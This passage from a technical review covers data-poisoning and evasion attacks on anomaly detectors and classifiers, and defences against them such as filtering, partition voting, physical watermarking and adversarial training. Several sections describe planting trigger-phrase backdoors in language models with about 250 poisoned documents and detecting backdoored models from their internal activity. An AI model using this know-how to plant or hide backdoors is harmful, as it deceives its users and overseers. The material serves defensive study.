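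Both studies used data from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant in Singapore that researchers use for security experiments. The dataset records 51 sensors, pumps and valves every second over seven normal days and four days that included 36 attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten attacks that involved false sensor readings. They left out five others because the sensors behaved so differently between the normal days and the attack days that the detector modelled them poorly.

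The detector caught all ten attacks at full size. Four evaded detection after Kravchik and Shabtai shrank them by between 31% and 67%, and one of those needed no poisoning because its reduced size put it below the detection threshold. Giving the detector data from two more related sensors stopped three of the four, and lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped the other.

### What changed in the second study

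In the 2021 study, all seven attacks that Kravchik and colleagues tried succeeded in at least one setting. Two of them were also in the earlier study, with the same four signals, threshold and input length, so their results can be compared fairly directly.

| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Kravchik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attack data | Recordings of real attacks on the plant | Clean training data with one sensor's readings altered |
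| Attacks that got through | 4 of 10, all at reduced size | 7 of 7 |
| Attacks 33 and 36, with four signals | Both failed, even at reduced size | Both succeeded, with one or two batches of poison |

The difference in attack data is probably the main reason. Many of the recorded attacks were extreme. In one, the reported water level was 1.8 on a scale where 1 was the highest value in the training data. The recordings also don't show what the true readings would have been during an attack, so Kravchik and colleagues made their own versions by applying the same kind of change to stretches of clean training data. Every signal except the false one therefore matched the training data exactly. In a recorded attack, other signals may have differed from the training data too.

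Other changes may have helped the attacker. The 2021 study dropped three attacks on pressure and flow sensors and kept only attacks on water levels. Its network could produce outputs twice as far from the middle of the range as anything in the training data, which left room for the baseline to widen. The 2021 paper doesn't cite the earlier one or test these explanations separately. It shows that an attacker can poison this type of detector when only one signal is abnormal, but the earlier failures give reason to doubt that real attacks would be as easy to hide.

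Even the successful attacks could require a lot of poisoned data. In tests on artificial wave-shaped signals, one of the larger attacks took 123 batches of poison, about 12 times the size of the clean training set. Given unlimited time, the attacker could get the detector to accept any attack within the network's output range. In a real plant, however, natural drift could undo the early steps of a long attack before the attacker finished, and an operator would have more time to notice it.

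Simple changes to the detector made the attack harder. Halving the threshold to 0.1 made many attacks fail. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 on SWaT without causing false alarms, so the default of 0.2 made the attack easier than necessary. Analysing longer stretches of readings also helped. On the artificial signals, they combined two detectors that used different lengths, with an alarm from either one counting as a detection. An attack that had needed 8 batches against one detector and 5 against the other needed 62 against both, because every batch had to pass both tests.

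In all these experiments, the plant couldn't react to the false readings. A working plant's controller responds to sensor readings, and its response may expose the poisoning or weaken its effect. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, extended the work to two more real datasets and to a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant whose controls respond to the poisoned readings. They still consider their methods effective, but emphasise that a plant that responds is harder to attack.

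### Eleven detectors with attacks in their training data

Attack data can also get into training without careful planning. Someone may label a recording wrongly, or an intruder may tamper with the archive used to build the detector. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* tested 11 detectors under these conditions, again with SWaT data. The researchers added attack records to the normal training data, equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of its size. They picked these records either at random or by how close they were to the average normal reading. They also tried adding noise to normal records.

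They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the scores for nine of the detectors, including the lowest score each reached under any type or amount of contamination.

| Detector | What it measures | F1, clean training | F1, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder (LSTM-AE) | Error in reconstructing 30 consecutive readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
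| Local outlier factor | How isolated a point is compared with its neighbours | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles between a point and its neighbours | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a single reading | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training point | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.81 | 0.75 |
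| PCA | What the main directions leave unexplained | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histograms | How rare each measurement's value is | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a point | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Clean performance was a poor guide to robustness. The five detectors with the highest clean scores all did worse under contamination than the four below them in the table. Adding 1% of random attack records cut the scores of four of those five by half or more. The nearest-neighbour detector, for example, fell from 0.85 to about 0.34.

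The way these detectors work explains much of the pattern. The nearest-neighbour detector accepts any event that has five training points close by. Five attack records can therefore make it accept new attacks that fall close to all five, no matter how many normal records the training data also contains. PCA and the histograms summarise the whole dataset, so bad records have little effect when they make up only 1% of it.

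PCA's stability here is consistent with the Abilene results because the attackers were different. Rubinstein and colleagues' attackers placed their extra traffic where it would tilt the detector towards one planned attack, whereas here nobody adjusted the attack records to suit any detector. PCA can tolerate a little bad data that was not chosen to exploit it and still be vulnerable to someone who understands it. The researchers did try a cleverer attack, choosing the records closest to the average reading, but in small amounts these often did less damage than records chosen at random. Adding noise had little effect, though they tried only one strength.

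Some details of the test probably exaggerate the damage. SWaT has a reading for every second, and for most detectors the researchers split the readings at random between training and test data. Neighbouring seconds of the same attack could therefore end up in both sets, so a detector that compares each reading with its closest neighbours would find almost identical attacks in its contaminated training data. The sequence autoencoder had a separate test period, but the attack records used to contaminate its training data came from a pool that overlapped with that period.

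The experiment also favours the defender because the researchers reset each detector's threshold after contamination, using clean validation data with correctly labelled attacks. Few plants are likely to have such a trusted reference. The limit α/v on the detection rate didn't apply here, because it applies when the defender sets the threshold on contaminated data. The ranking may also change with better tuning, since the researchers tuned only PCA and the support vector machine among the nine detectors that weren't neural networks.

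### Malware that has to pass two models

A company may use one model, a classifier, to label programs as malicious or harmless, and a second, called a drift detector, to pick out programs unlike the training data for analysts to inspect. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the drift detector doesn't rank it among the 500 most unusual programs in a month of new samples. The month's samples were either 6,212 Windows programs or 4,103 Android apps, so the analysts could inspect roughly a tenth of them.

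The attacker designs one fixed change that can be added to any malicious program without breaking it. In the Windows data, the change altered at most 17 of the 2,381 features the classifier uses. For a poisoning attack, the attacker also adds the change to harmless programs, which enter the training data with correct labels. The table shows how often altered malware passed the classifier alone, with and without poisoning. The attacker designed these changes using a copy of the classifier trained on a tenth of the data.

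| Programs | Limit on the change | Evasion only | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 25% of the feature range | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows | 50% of the feature range | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Windows | 100% of the feature range | 100% | 100% |
| Android | 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android | 200 features | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Android | 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

Evasion alone accounts for most of the high success rates reported with poisoning. Poisoning made a substantial difference only when the attacker had to keep the change small. In one Windows test, where the attacker designed the change with a small autoencoder, poisoning lowered the success rate from 96% to 91%.

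A larger change to a program could help the attacker succeed more often against the classifier alone but less often against the classifier and a drift detector together. CADE, one of the two drift detectors that Yang and colleagues tested, uses an autoencoder to turn each program into a point and measures how far it lies from the centre of each class. A larger change makes the classifier more confident that a program is harmless, but it can also produce a combination of features that no real program has. CADE then places the program far from the harmless centre, and the program is sent to an analyst.

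Adding more poison could also work against the attacker. CADE's autoencoder has to reconstruct the poisoned programs accurately, so it has to keep them apart from one another, and only so many fit near the centre of the harmless programs. In one Windows test with a small autoencoder, increasing the poison from 100 programs to 1,000 doubled the distance between the disguised malware and that centre. With a larger autoencoder, the distance fell slightly, so a defender can't rely on this effect.

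The other drift detector, Transcendent, measures how far a program lies from the boundary between harmless and malicious. A large change often moves malware far into the harmless side, where Transcendent doesn't flag it, even if CADE would. Transcendent was also much easier to evade when it used the classifier's own internal representation than when it used an autoencoder's. A second model seems to add the most protection when it measures something the first doesn't.

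Yang and colleagues assumed that every new program the defender added during retraining came from the attacker. This strongly favours the attacker, because in practice harmless and malicious programs from other people would dilute the poison.

### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that larger training sets did not make language models harder to poison. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The bounds on poisoning a centroid, by contrast, depend on the attacker's share of the data, which suggests that an attacker would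 need more poison as the training set grows.

This is consistent with the bounds, because a triggered behaviour is different from a shifted average. If 250 bad points each lie one radius from the centre of a million points, they move the average by 0.00025 radii. With 20 million points, they move it a twentieth as far. But a model can learn what follows the trigger phrase without changing what it does elsewhere. If the phrase appears nowhere else, the attacker supplies 100% of the examples that contain it, however large the training set is. No cap applies to an attacker with that share, as at the chemical plant.

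The nearest-neighbour detector on SWaT has the same weakness, since five records near the planned attack are enough to get that attack accepted, however large the training set is. A centroid detector resists this only because it is too simple to learn such exceptions. It has one centre and one radius, so the attacker has to move the whole region it accepts as normal to get a distant point accepted.

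Nobody has proved that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays constant as language models grow. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained is small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. An attacker may need more examples to teach something more complicated, such as writing insecure code only for certain users. The defender may also be able to learn the trigger, as in Kaneko's tests, but only after finding the poisoned documents, and 250 are easy to overlook among billions.

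## Experiments on protecting the baseline

Every way of protecting a baseline relies on something that the defender assumes the attacker can't change, such as most of the training data, a limit on the number of bad items, an older record, the laws of physics or a secret.

### Filtering out suspicious data

The simplest defence is to remove unusual items before training. It relies on most of the data being genuine and on poison looking different from it. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, tried this against "optimal" attacks, which place poison wherever it most damages a linear classifier. Those attacks were not designed to evade filtering, so the poison lay far from the genuine data and a filter removed much of its effect. A cruder attack, which mislabels ordinary items, did less damage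 than the optimal attacks to an unprotected classifier but more to a protected one, because its poison was much harder to filter out.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed poison to pass the filters. They tested five, each of which discarded the most unusual 5% of each class:

- Two measured how far an item lay from the average of its class, either in every direction or only along the line between the two class averages.
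- One measured how badly a model trained on all the data fitted the item.
- One measured how much of the item the main directions of variation left unexplained.
- One measured the distance to the item's fifth-nearest neighbour.

The attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The filters could discard more than that, so a perfect filter could have removed all the poison. Despite the filters, the attack raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% with only about 124 poisoned emails, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. Older attacks failed against the same filters.

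The filters are anomaly detectors that learn what is normal from data that includes the poison. Poisoned items placed close together are one another's nearest neighbours, so the last filter doesn't flag them. The model also tends to fit a tight cluster more closely, which helps the poison pass the filter that looks for badly fitted items. For these classifiers, Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker can do as much damage with all the poison at just two points, one in each class, as with any other arrangement, as long as the region the filter accepts stays fixed. The class averages are harder to shift with 3% poison, so the attacker searches inside the accepted region for the most damaging positions. Their fastest attack first picks a bad model that still fits the clean training data well, then calculates poison that makes training end near that model. It took 27 seconds to raise the spam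 classifier's error to 17%, while a more direct search took almost five hours.

Filtering did protect a classifier that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, and its error rate barely changed. Those two classes are well separated, and earlier work had proved that the filters based on class averages protect this dataset against small amounts of poison. The attacker also had advantages that a real one might lack, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. When the defender trained the model differently than the attacker expected, the filter that looks for badly fitted items prevented much of the damage, but the other four filters did not. A person might also notice poisoned emails whose word counts match no grammatical sentence.

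*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that got past existing defences without being tailored to any of them. It targets models that predict a number, such as the wear on a machine part. The attacker balances damage against the risk of detection, using more poisoned points but making each one less extreme. This is realistic for sensors, since many devices come from the same supplier and share the same flaw, so compromising more of them takes little extra effort. Some defences left the model worse off than no defence. Most of them also require the defender to specify what share of the data is poisoned, which a real defender rarely knows.

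*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids that requirement. It trains an autoencoder and records how closely each item resembles its reconstruction in the early rounds of training. Contaminated items tend to follow unusual paths over those rounds, so the method removes items whose paths resemble few others. Across eight detectors and ten datasets, cleaning raised the F1 score by an average of 11.2%. The method assumes that bad items are sparse. An attacker who submits many similar ones could break that assumption, much as the clustered poison defeated the nearest-neighbour filter. The method also discards rare honest behaviour, which the detector may then flag when it recurs.

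### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A defender who can't recognise poison may still limit the effect of each poisoned item. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each item to a part using only the item's content, so adding one item can't move any of the others. Each added item therefore affects only one model and can change at most one vote.

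Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and 600 models label a program malicious while 300 label it harmless. Each poisoned item can switch one vote from "malicious" to "harmless", which narrows the gap by two, so 150 such changes would tie the vote at 450 each. The answer is safe against 149 added items, or 150 if the tie-breaking rule favours "malicious". Altering an existing item counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered version may land in a different part. In general, the number of changes an answer can withstand is about half the gap between the top two vote counts.

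The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker designs the poison, but accuracy is lower because each model is trained on so little data. The table gives results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column is the number of additions or removals that at least half of the test images can withstand and still get the correct label.

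| Images | Parts | Accuracy without poison | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

With 1,000 parts, each model for the photographs trains on about 50 images and is right only 23% of the time. Splitting works much better if the defender can trust the images but not their labels. Every model can then use features learned from all the images, and splitting into 1,000 parts withstands 392 wrong labels with 89% accuracy.

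Most of this drawback may be unavoidable. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get an input right, then no defence with N training examples can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, partition-and-vote with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each item to train several models. However, some data is too sparse to split much. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks in which both the labels and the links may be poisoned. The data could be split into only about ten parts in practice, which gave hardly any guarantee against even one poisoned label or link.

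### Newer guarantees

The vote-counting argument assumes that a single bad item completely controls a model. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many wrong labels it would take to change each model's answer. In one test on the photographs, with the data split into 10 parts, the classification of the median correctly classified image withstood 219 wrong labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. They conclude that splitting the data into many parts can waste the robustness of models that are already hard to influence. But Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models, which were of a different type, withstood 392, so fewer parts aren't always better. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones.

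The same idea could help protect the nearest-neighbour detector that five attack records can poison. Suppose the defender splits the data into 101 parts, trains a detector on each, and all 101 flag the attack. The attacker then has to change the votes of 51 detectors. Each added record reaches only one detector, so the vote count alone guarantees safety against 50 added records. A defender who knows that poisoning each detector takes five similar records can guarantee safety against 254, because the attacker needs 51 × 5 = 255. However, each detector has only about 1% of the normal records, so rare legitimate events are more likely to look isolated and cause false alarms.

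Such a guarantee also has to cover the whole period the training data comes from. If the detector trains on 30 days of data, an attacker who sends nine poisoned records a day gets 270 into the training set, which is more than 254. On a site with 10,000 requests a day, nine records are less than 0.1% of the traffic. Most guarantees also assume that the attacker poisons the data once, before training begins. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker who watches a model learn and adapts can do much more damage, and they develop bounds for that case.

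*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended voting to language models. They split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the group call a different valid tool. The group picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. That comparison doesn't show how much splitting the data reduced accuracy, since a single model fine-tuned on all the examples might have done better. Running the 500 copies one after another on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3, though running them in parallel would remove most of the delay.

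The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same model, so a backdoor already in that model could affect every vote. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to plant a trigger during the original training. Protecting that stage in the same way would mean training hundreds of language models, each on a small fraction of the text.

Voting can protect against more poisoning than its guarantee covers. In a separate test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the examples used to teach models which answers people prefer. With only 20 parts, the guarantee can cover at most about ten poisoned examples, but voting still reduced the attack's success rate from as much as 49% to below 6%. The attack was an existing one, so this result is weaker evidence of how well voting works against an attacker who plans for it.

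### Keeping an older record

A defender can also stop updating the baseline, or limit how far new data can move it. Suppose the temperature of the chemical tank normally rises by half a degree a week for 12 weeks, from 60 degrees in winter to 66 in summer. As before, the alarm sounds at any reading more than 4 degrees from the baseline, and the intruder wants to reach 80. The table compares four policies when the intruder starts in winter.

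| Policy | Time until 80 degrees raises no alarm | Honest readings in summer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain every week without limits | 6 weeks | No false alarms |
| Never retrain | Never | False alarms from the ninth week |
| Move the baseline by at most 0.5 degrees a week | 32 weeks | No false alarms |
| Same limit, and never move it above 66 | Never | No false alarms |

The limit on speed has to be at least as high as the speed of honest drift, and an attacker can always move at that speed, so the limit delays the attack without preventing it. The limit on total movement does prevent it, but the intruder can still gradually raise the tank to 70 degrees and hold it there, even in winter. If honest behaviour can drift by a distance B and the detector's radius is r, any attack within B + r of the original baseline will eventually pass.

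The defender also has to know B in advance, which is often as hard as setting a fixed cut-off. Sudden legitimate changes are also a problem. If the plant starts making a product that needs 68 degrees, a baseline that moves half a degree a week will cause false alarms for eight weeks. Someone could reset the baseline by hand, but the intruder might then try to persuade that person that a new product caused the change.

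All of these policies depend on the original record being clean. If it wasn't, freezing the baseline makes the problem worse, because it preserves the early poison, which a detector that keeps replacing its data would eventually discard.

A defender who must retrain can set aside some clean data and use it to check the retrained model. Paudice and colleagues describe an earlier defence that discards training items if they make a classifier perform worse. It worked against some attacks, but it was slow because testing each item meant retraining the model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe a related method that looks for the training items that most influence the model's errors on a small trusted set.

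Clean normal data can reveal that a baseline has moved, but may not reveal that it has widened. After six weeks of the original attack, the tank's detector would flag trusted readings of 60 degrees. In Kravchik and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had to avoid false alarms, so the poisoned water-plant detectors still accepted normal readings. To detect that kind of poisoning, the defender would also need trusted examples of attacks similar to the one the intruder is planning.

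### Whether a drift alarm can reveal poisoning

Many systems that learn continuously include a drift detector, which raises an alarm when the data or the model's errors change. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested whether such an alarm could also warn of poisoning, using traffic from internet-connected devices such as cameras. They altered up to 100% of the training samples, either by changing labels at random or by adding random noise to the measurements, and recorded the alarms from a detector that tracks changes in the pattern of a classifier's errors.

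The alarms rarely coincided with poisoned samples. In one run with 40% of samples poisoned by noise, the method raised 24 alarms, and only one fell on a poisoned sample. In the runs with changed labels, no alarms fell on poisoned samples.

These figures are hard to interpret. Alarms placed at random would have hit about 10 poisoned samples in the first case. In the runs where every label was changed, any alarm during training should have fallen on a poisoned sample, yet none did. The alarms and the poison may therefore have come from different parts of the data. Several classifiers also scored exactly what they would by always guessing the most common class (94.2% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.914), so their errors may have carried little information about the traffic.

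The number of alarms is more informative, but it didn't reliably separate poisoned runs from clean ones. One simple classifier set off 13 alarms with no poison, 13 with 40% of labels changed and 10 with all of them changed. Another set off none without poison and 15 with 40% of labels changed, but a third set off 2 in one clean run and 13 in another, so similar differences can arise without any attack. The study used a single dataset and didn't repeat its runs to measure this variation.

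A better experiment would still face a limit, because an attack can produce the same readings as a normal change. If the intruder raises the tank's temperature by half a degree a week in spring, the readings match those from an ordinary spring. The total variation distance between the two is zero, so no test on those readings can tell them apart. A drift alarm can prompt someone to look for the cause, but they need other information to find it, such as the weather or the heater's settings. The alarm may also miss an attacker who moves slowly enough, and an honest engineer's careless change can set it off.

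### Physical laws and secret signals

The laws of physics provide a check that an attacker can't retrain. If water flows into a tank at 10 litres a minute and out at 8, the tank should gain 120 litres in an hour. If the level sensor shows no change, then either the sensor or a flow meter is wrong, or the tank is leaking. The yearly stocktake at the fuel depot worked the same way, comparing what should have been there with what was.

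An attacker who controls the level sensor and both flow meters can still defeat such checks by inventing readings that agree with one another. Small measurement errors also add up. If the defender can measure the net flow only to within 0.1 litres a minute, an attacker could hide a loss of 144 litres a day, unless someone measures the tank's contents independently. The check works best when there is at least one measurement the attacker cannot alter.

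An attacker can also record genuine readings and replay them during an attack, as Stuxnet did. Because the readings are genuine, they are physically consistent and match the baseline. In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence now known as physical watermarking. The controller adds small random changes to its commands and checks whether the sensor readings reflect them. Replayed readings fail this check because they reflect earlier random changes.

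Suppose the controller nudges the heater up or down each minute on a secret coin flip, w = +1 or −1, and each nudge changes the next temperature reading y by d. If ŷ is the reading that the defender would expect without the nudge, the defender computes the average

S = [w₁(y₁ − ŷ₁) + … + wₙ(yₙ − ŷₙ)] / n

S is close to d for genuine readings and close to 0 for a recording. If each reading has random noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in S is about σ/√n. With a nudge of 0.05 degrees and noise of 0.5 degrees, the defender needs about 1,600 readings to catch 95% of replays with a 1% false-alarm rate. At one reading a minute, that takes about 26 hours. Doubling the nudge cuts the time to less than 7 hours but disturbs the process more.

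The square-root law that helped the fuel thief helps the defender here, because a signal too weak to notice in one reading becomes clear over many. The current commands must stay secret, because an attacker who sees them and knows how the tank responds can calculate convincing false readings. The method also would not detect the intruder in the original example, who really did heat the tank, because those readings were true and responded to the heater as they should.

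### Looking inside the model

The defences described so far examine a model's data or its outputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection instead looks for unusual computation inside the model. The bank's backdoored loan model approves both an honest applicant with a high income and a dishonest one with the secret signature, so the outputs look equally normal. But the model reaches the two answers in different ways, and a detector that could measure this difference would flag the second approval.

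*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) considers a defender who has the finished model and a trusted set of examples on which it behaves normally, but knows nothing about how the model was trained. The method compares each new input with the trusted examples using influence functions, which estimate how much two examples depend on the same model parameters. If an answer depends on parameters that matter little for any trusted example, the model may have used a mechanism that it doesn't use on the trusted set.

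In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors on language models trained to behave differently in particular contexts. The detectors were trained on a model's internal activity in one setting, then used to flag examples from a second setting that differed substantially from those in the first. Some distinguished the two sets of examples very well on certain tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the approach could be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

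A defender can't tell in advance which of those cases a new backdoor will resemble, so an average score over the tasks would be a poor guide to safety. A new kind of legitimate loan application could also cause a false alarm if it led the model to use parameters that no trusted example needed. The trusted set is itself a baseline, so if an attacker gets a few applications with the secret signature into it, the detector will treat the backdoor's mechanism as normal.

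## Training models on attacks, and what it costs

Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a trained model, so protecting the training data does not defend against them. The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which the defender repeatedly attacks the model while it learns and teaches it the right answers on the altered inputs. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where the attacker changes every pixel slightly to get a wrong label.

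### The inner search and the outer update

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on an input x whose correct label is y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each input with the worst loss that an attacker could cause there:

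min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, and E is the average over the data. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the attacker may move each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. If the worst-case loss on an input is small, no change in S will fool the model there, however the attacker searches for one, but a change outside S might.

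The difficulty is the inner search. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so nobody can try every combination of changes. Mądry and colleagues approximate the search with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point in the allowed region around x.
2. For each colour value, work out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it a small step α in that direction.
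3. If a value has moved beyond the limit, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, say ten times.
5. Update the model's parameters as in ordinary training, but using the altered input with its correct label.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

where Π moves a point back into the allowed region. If this search misses the worst change, the model never learns to resist it. To see how likely that was, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The searches ended in many different places, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to find anything much worse, though isolated worse points could still exist.

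They also found that robust models have to be larger. An ordinary model only has to separate the training images from one another, but a robust one also has to keep its boundary clear of the whole region around each image, so the boundary has to be more complicated.

### Why robust models give up weak evidence

A linear classifier shows what this training changes. It multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and picks a class according to whether the total is positive or negative. An attacker who can change every feature by up to e can push each one in the harmful direction, which cuts the score by

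e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

With e = 0.05, an attack can lower the score of a classifier with 100 weights of 0.1 by 0.5, but the score of one with a single weight of 1 by only 0.05. If every feature instead has independent random noise of the same size, both scores are equally noisy.

Suppose one strong feature averages 0.3 in the first class and −0.3 in the second, and 100 weak features average 0.05 and −0.05. Each feature has independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Classifying with a single weak feature is right only 60% of the time, but using all 100 together is more accurate than using the strong one, as long as no one attacks.

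| Features used | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack (e = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 weak ones | 99.4% | 50% |
| The strong one | 93.3% | 89.4% |
| All 101, weighted for unaltered data | 99.8% | 74% |

The attacker can move each weak feature by 0.05, which cancels its average and leaves only noise. The best classifier against this attacker therefore gives the weak features zero weight, even though they were the most useful evidence on unaltered data.

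Careful attackers may leave only faint traces. The best detector at the fuel depot added up 10,000 deliveries, each short by an average of 0.004 litres. A detector trained to withstand changes of that size in every reading would learn to ignore the theft.

### Choosing the trade-off with TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give a starker example. The inputs lie on a line divided into stripes of width e, and the correct label alternates from one stripe to the next. A rule that follows the stripes makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, but an attacker who can move an input by e can always push it into a neighbouring stripe, where the rule mislabels it. A rule that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

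They divide the errors under attack into two parts. Some inputs get the wrong label even without an attack. Others get the right label but lie so close to the boundary that an allowed change can flip it. Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + β × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term penalises wrong answers on the unaltered input x. The second penalises the difference between the model's answers on x and on x′, the allowed alteration that changes the answer most. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so unlabelled data can help too. The defender chooses β, the weight on robustness. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 for a fairly small network, which Zhang and colleagues attacked with 20 steps of PGD.

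| Weight on robustness (β) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Clean accuracy is measured on unaltered images, and robust accuracy on images that an attacker has altered within the stated limits. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by about 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 5. On handwritten digits, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only about 0.1 points, probably because the digits are easier to tell apart.

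### The record

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists nearly a hundred models trained to resist the standard CIFAR-10 attack. It tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if anyone finds a stronger attack. The table gives selected results from the leaderboard as of April 2026.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, best known attack |
|---|---|---|
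| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.6% | 73.1% |
| Top-ranked model (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% |

MeanSparse has the highest score under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but a further attack lowered it to 73.10%, below the top-ranked model. A newer model, trained with TRADES in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), may be better than both. It gets 95.76% on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack, but it isn't on the April list, and a stronger attack might lower its score as one did MeanSparse's.

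Much of the progress since TRADES has come from more training data, mostly images generated by other models. The top-ranked model trained on 300 million of them. A smaller version of Wu and colleagues' model reached 77% clean and 57% robust accuracy when trained on the real images alone, and 94% and 74% when nine tenths of the images were synthetic. Since both accuracies rose, part of the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness must have been due to a shortage of data.

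Even so, the best models get about a quarter of attacked images wrong, though a person would hardly notice the changes. A few of the altered images no longer clearly show the original object and fool people too, so perfect accuracy isn't quite the right target. Partly for this reason, an estimate cited by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* has robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 leveling off near 90%.

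### The price in accuracy and computing

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not how well an ordinary model would have done. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 robust models. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lost on average compared with ordinary ones. The last column covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found a published result for an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

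| Images and attack | Robust models | Below the best ordinary model | Below the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small change to every value | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

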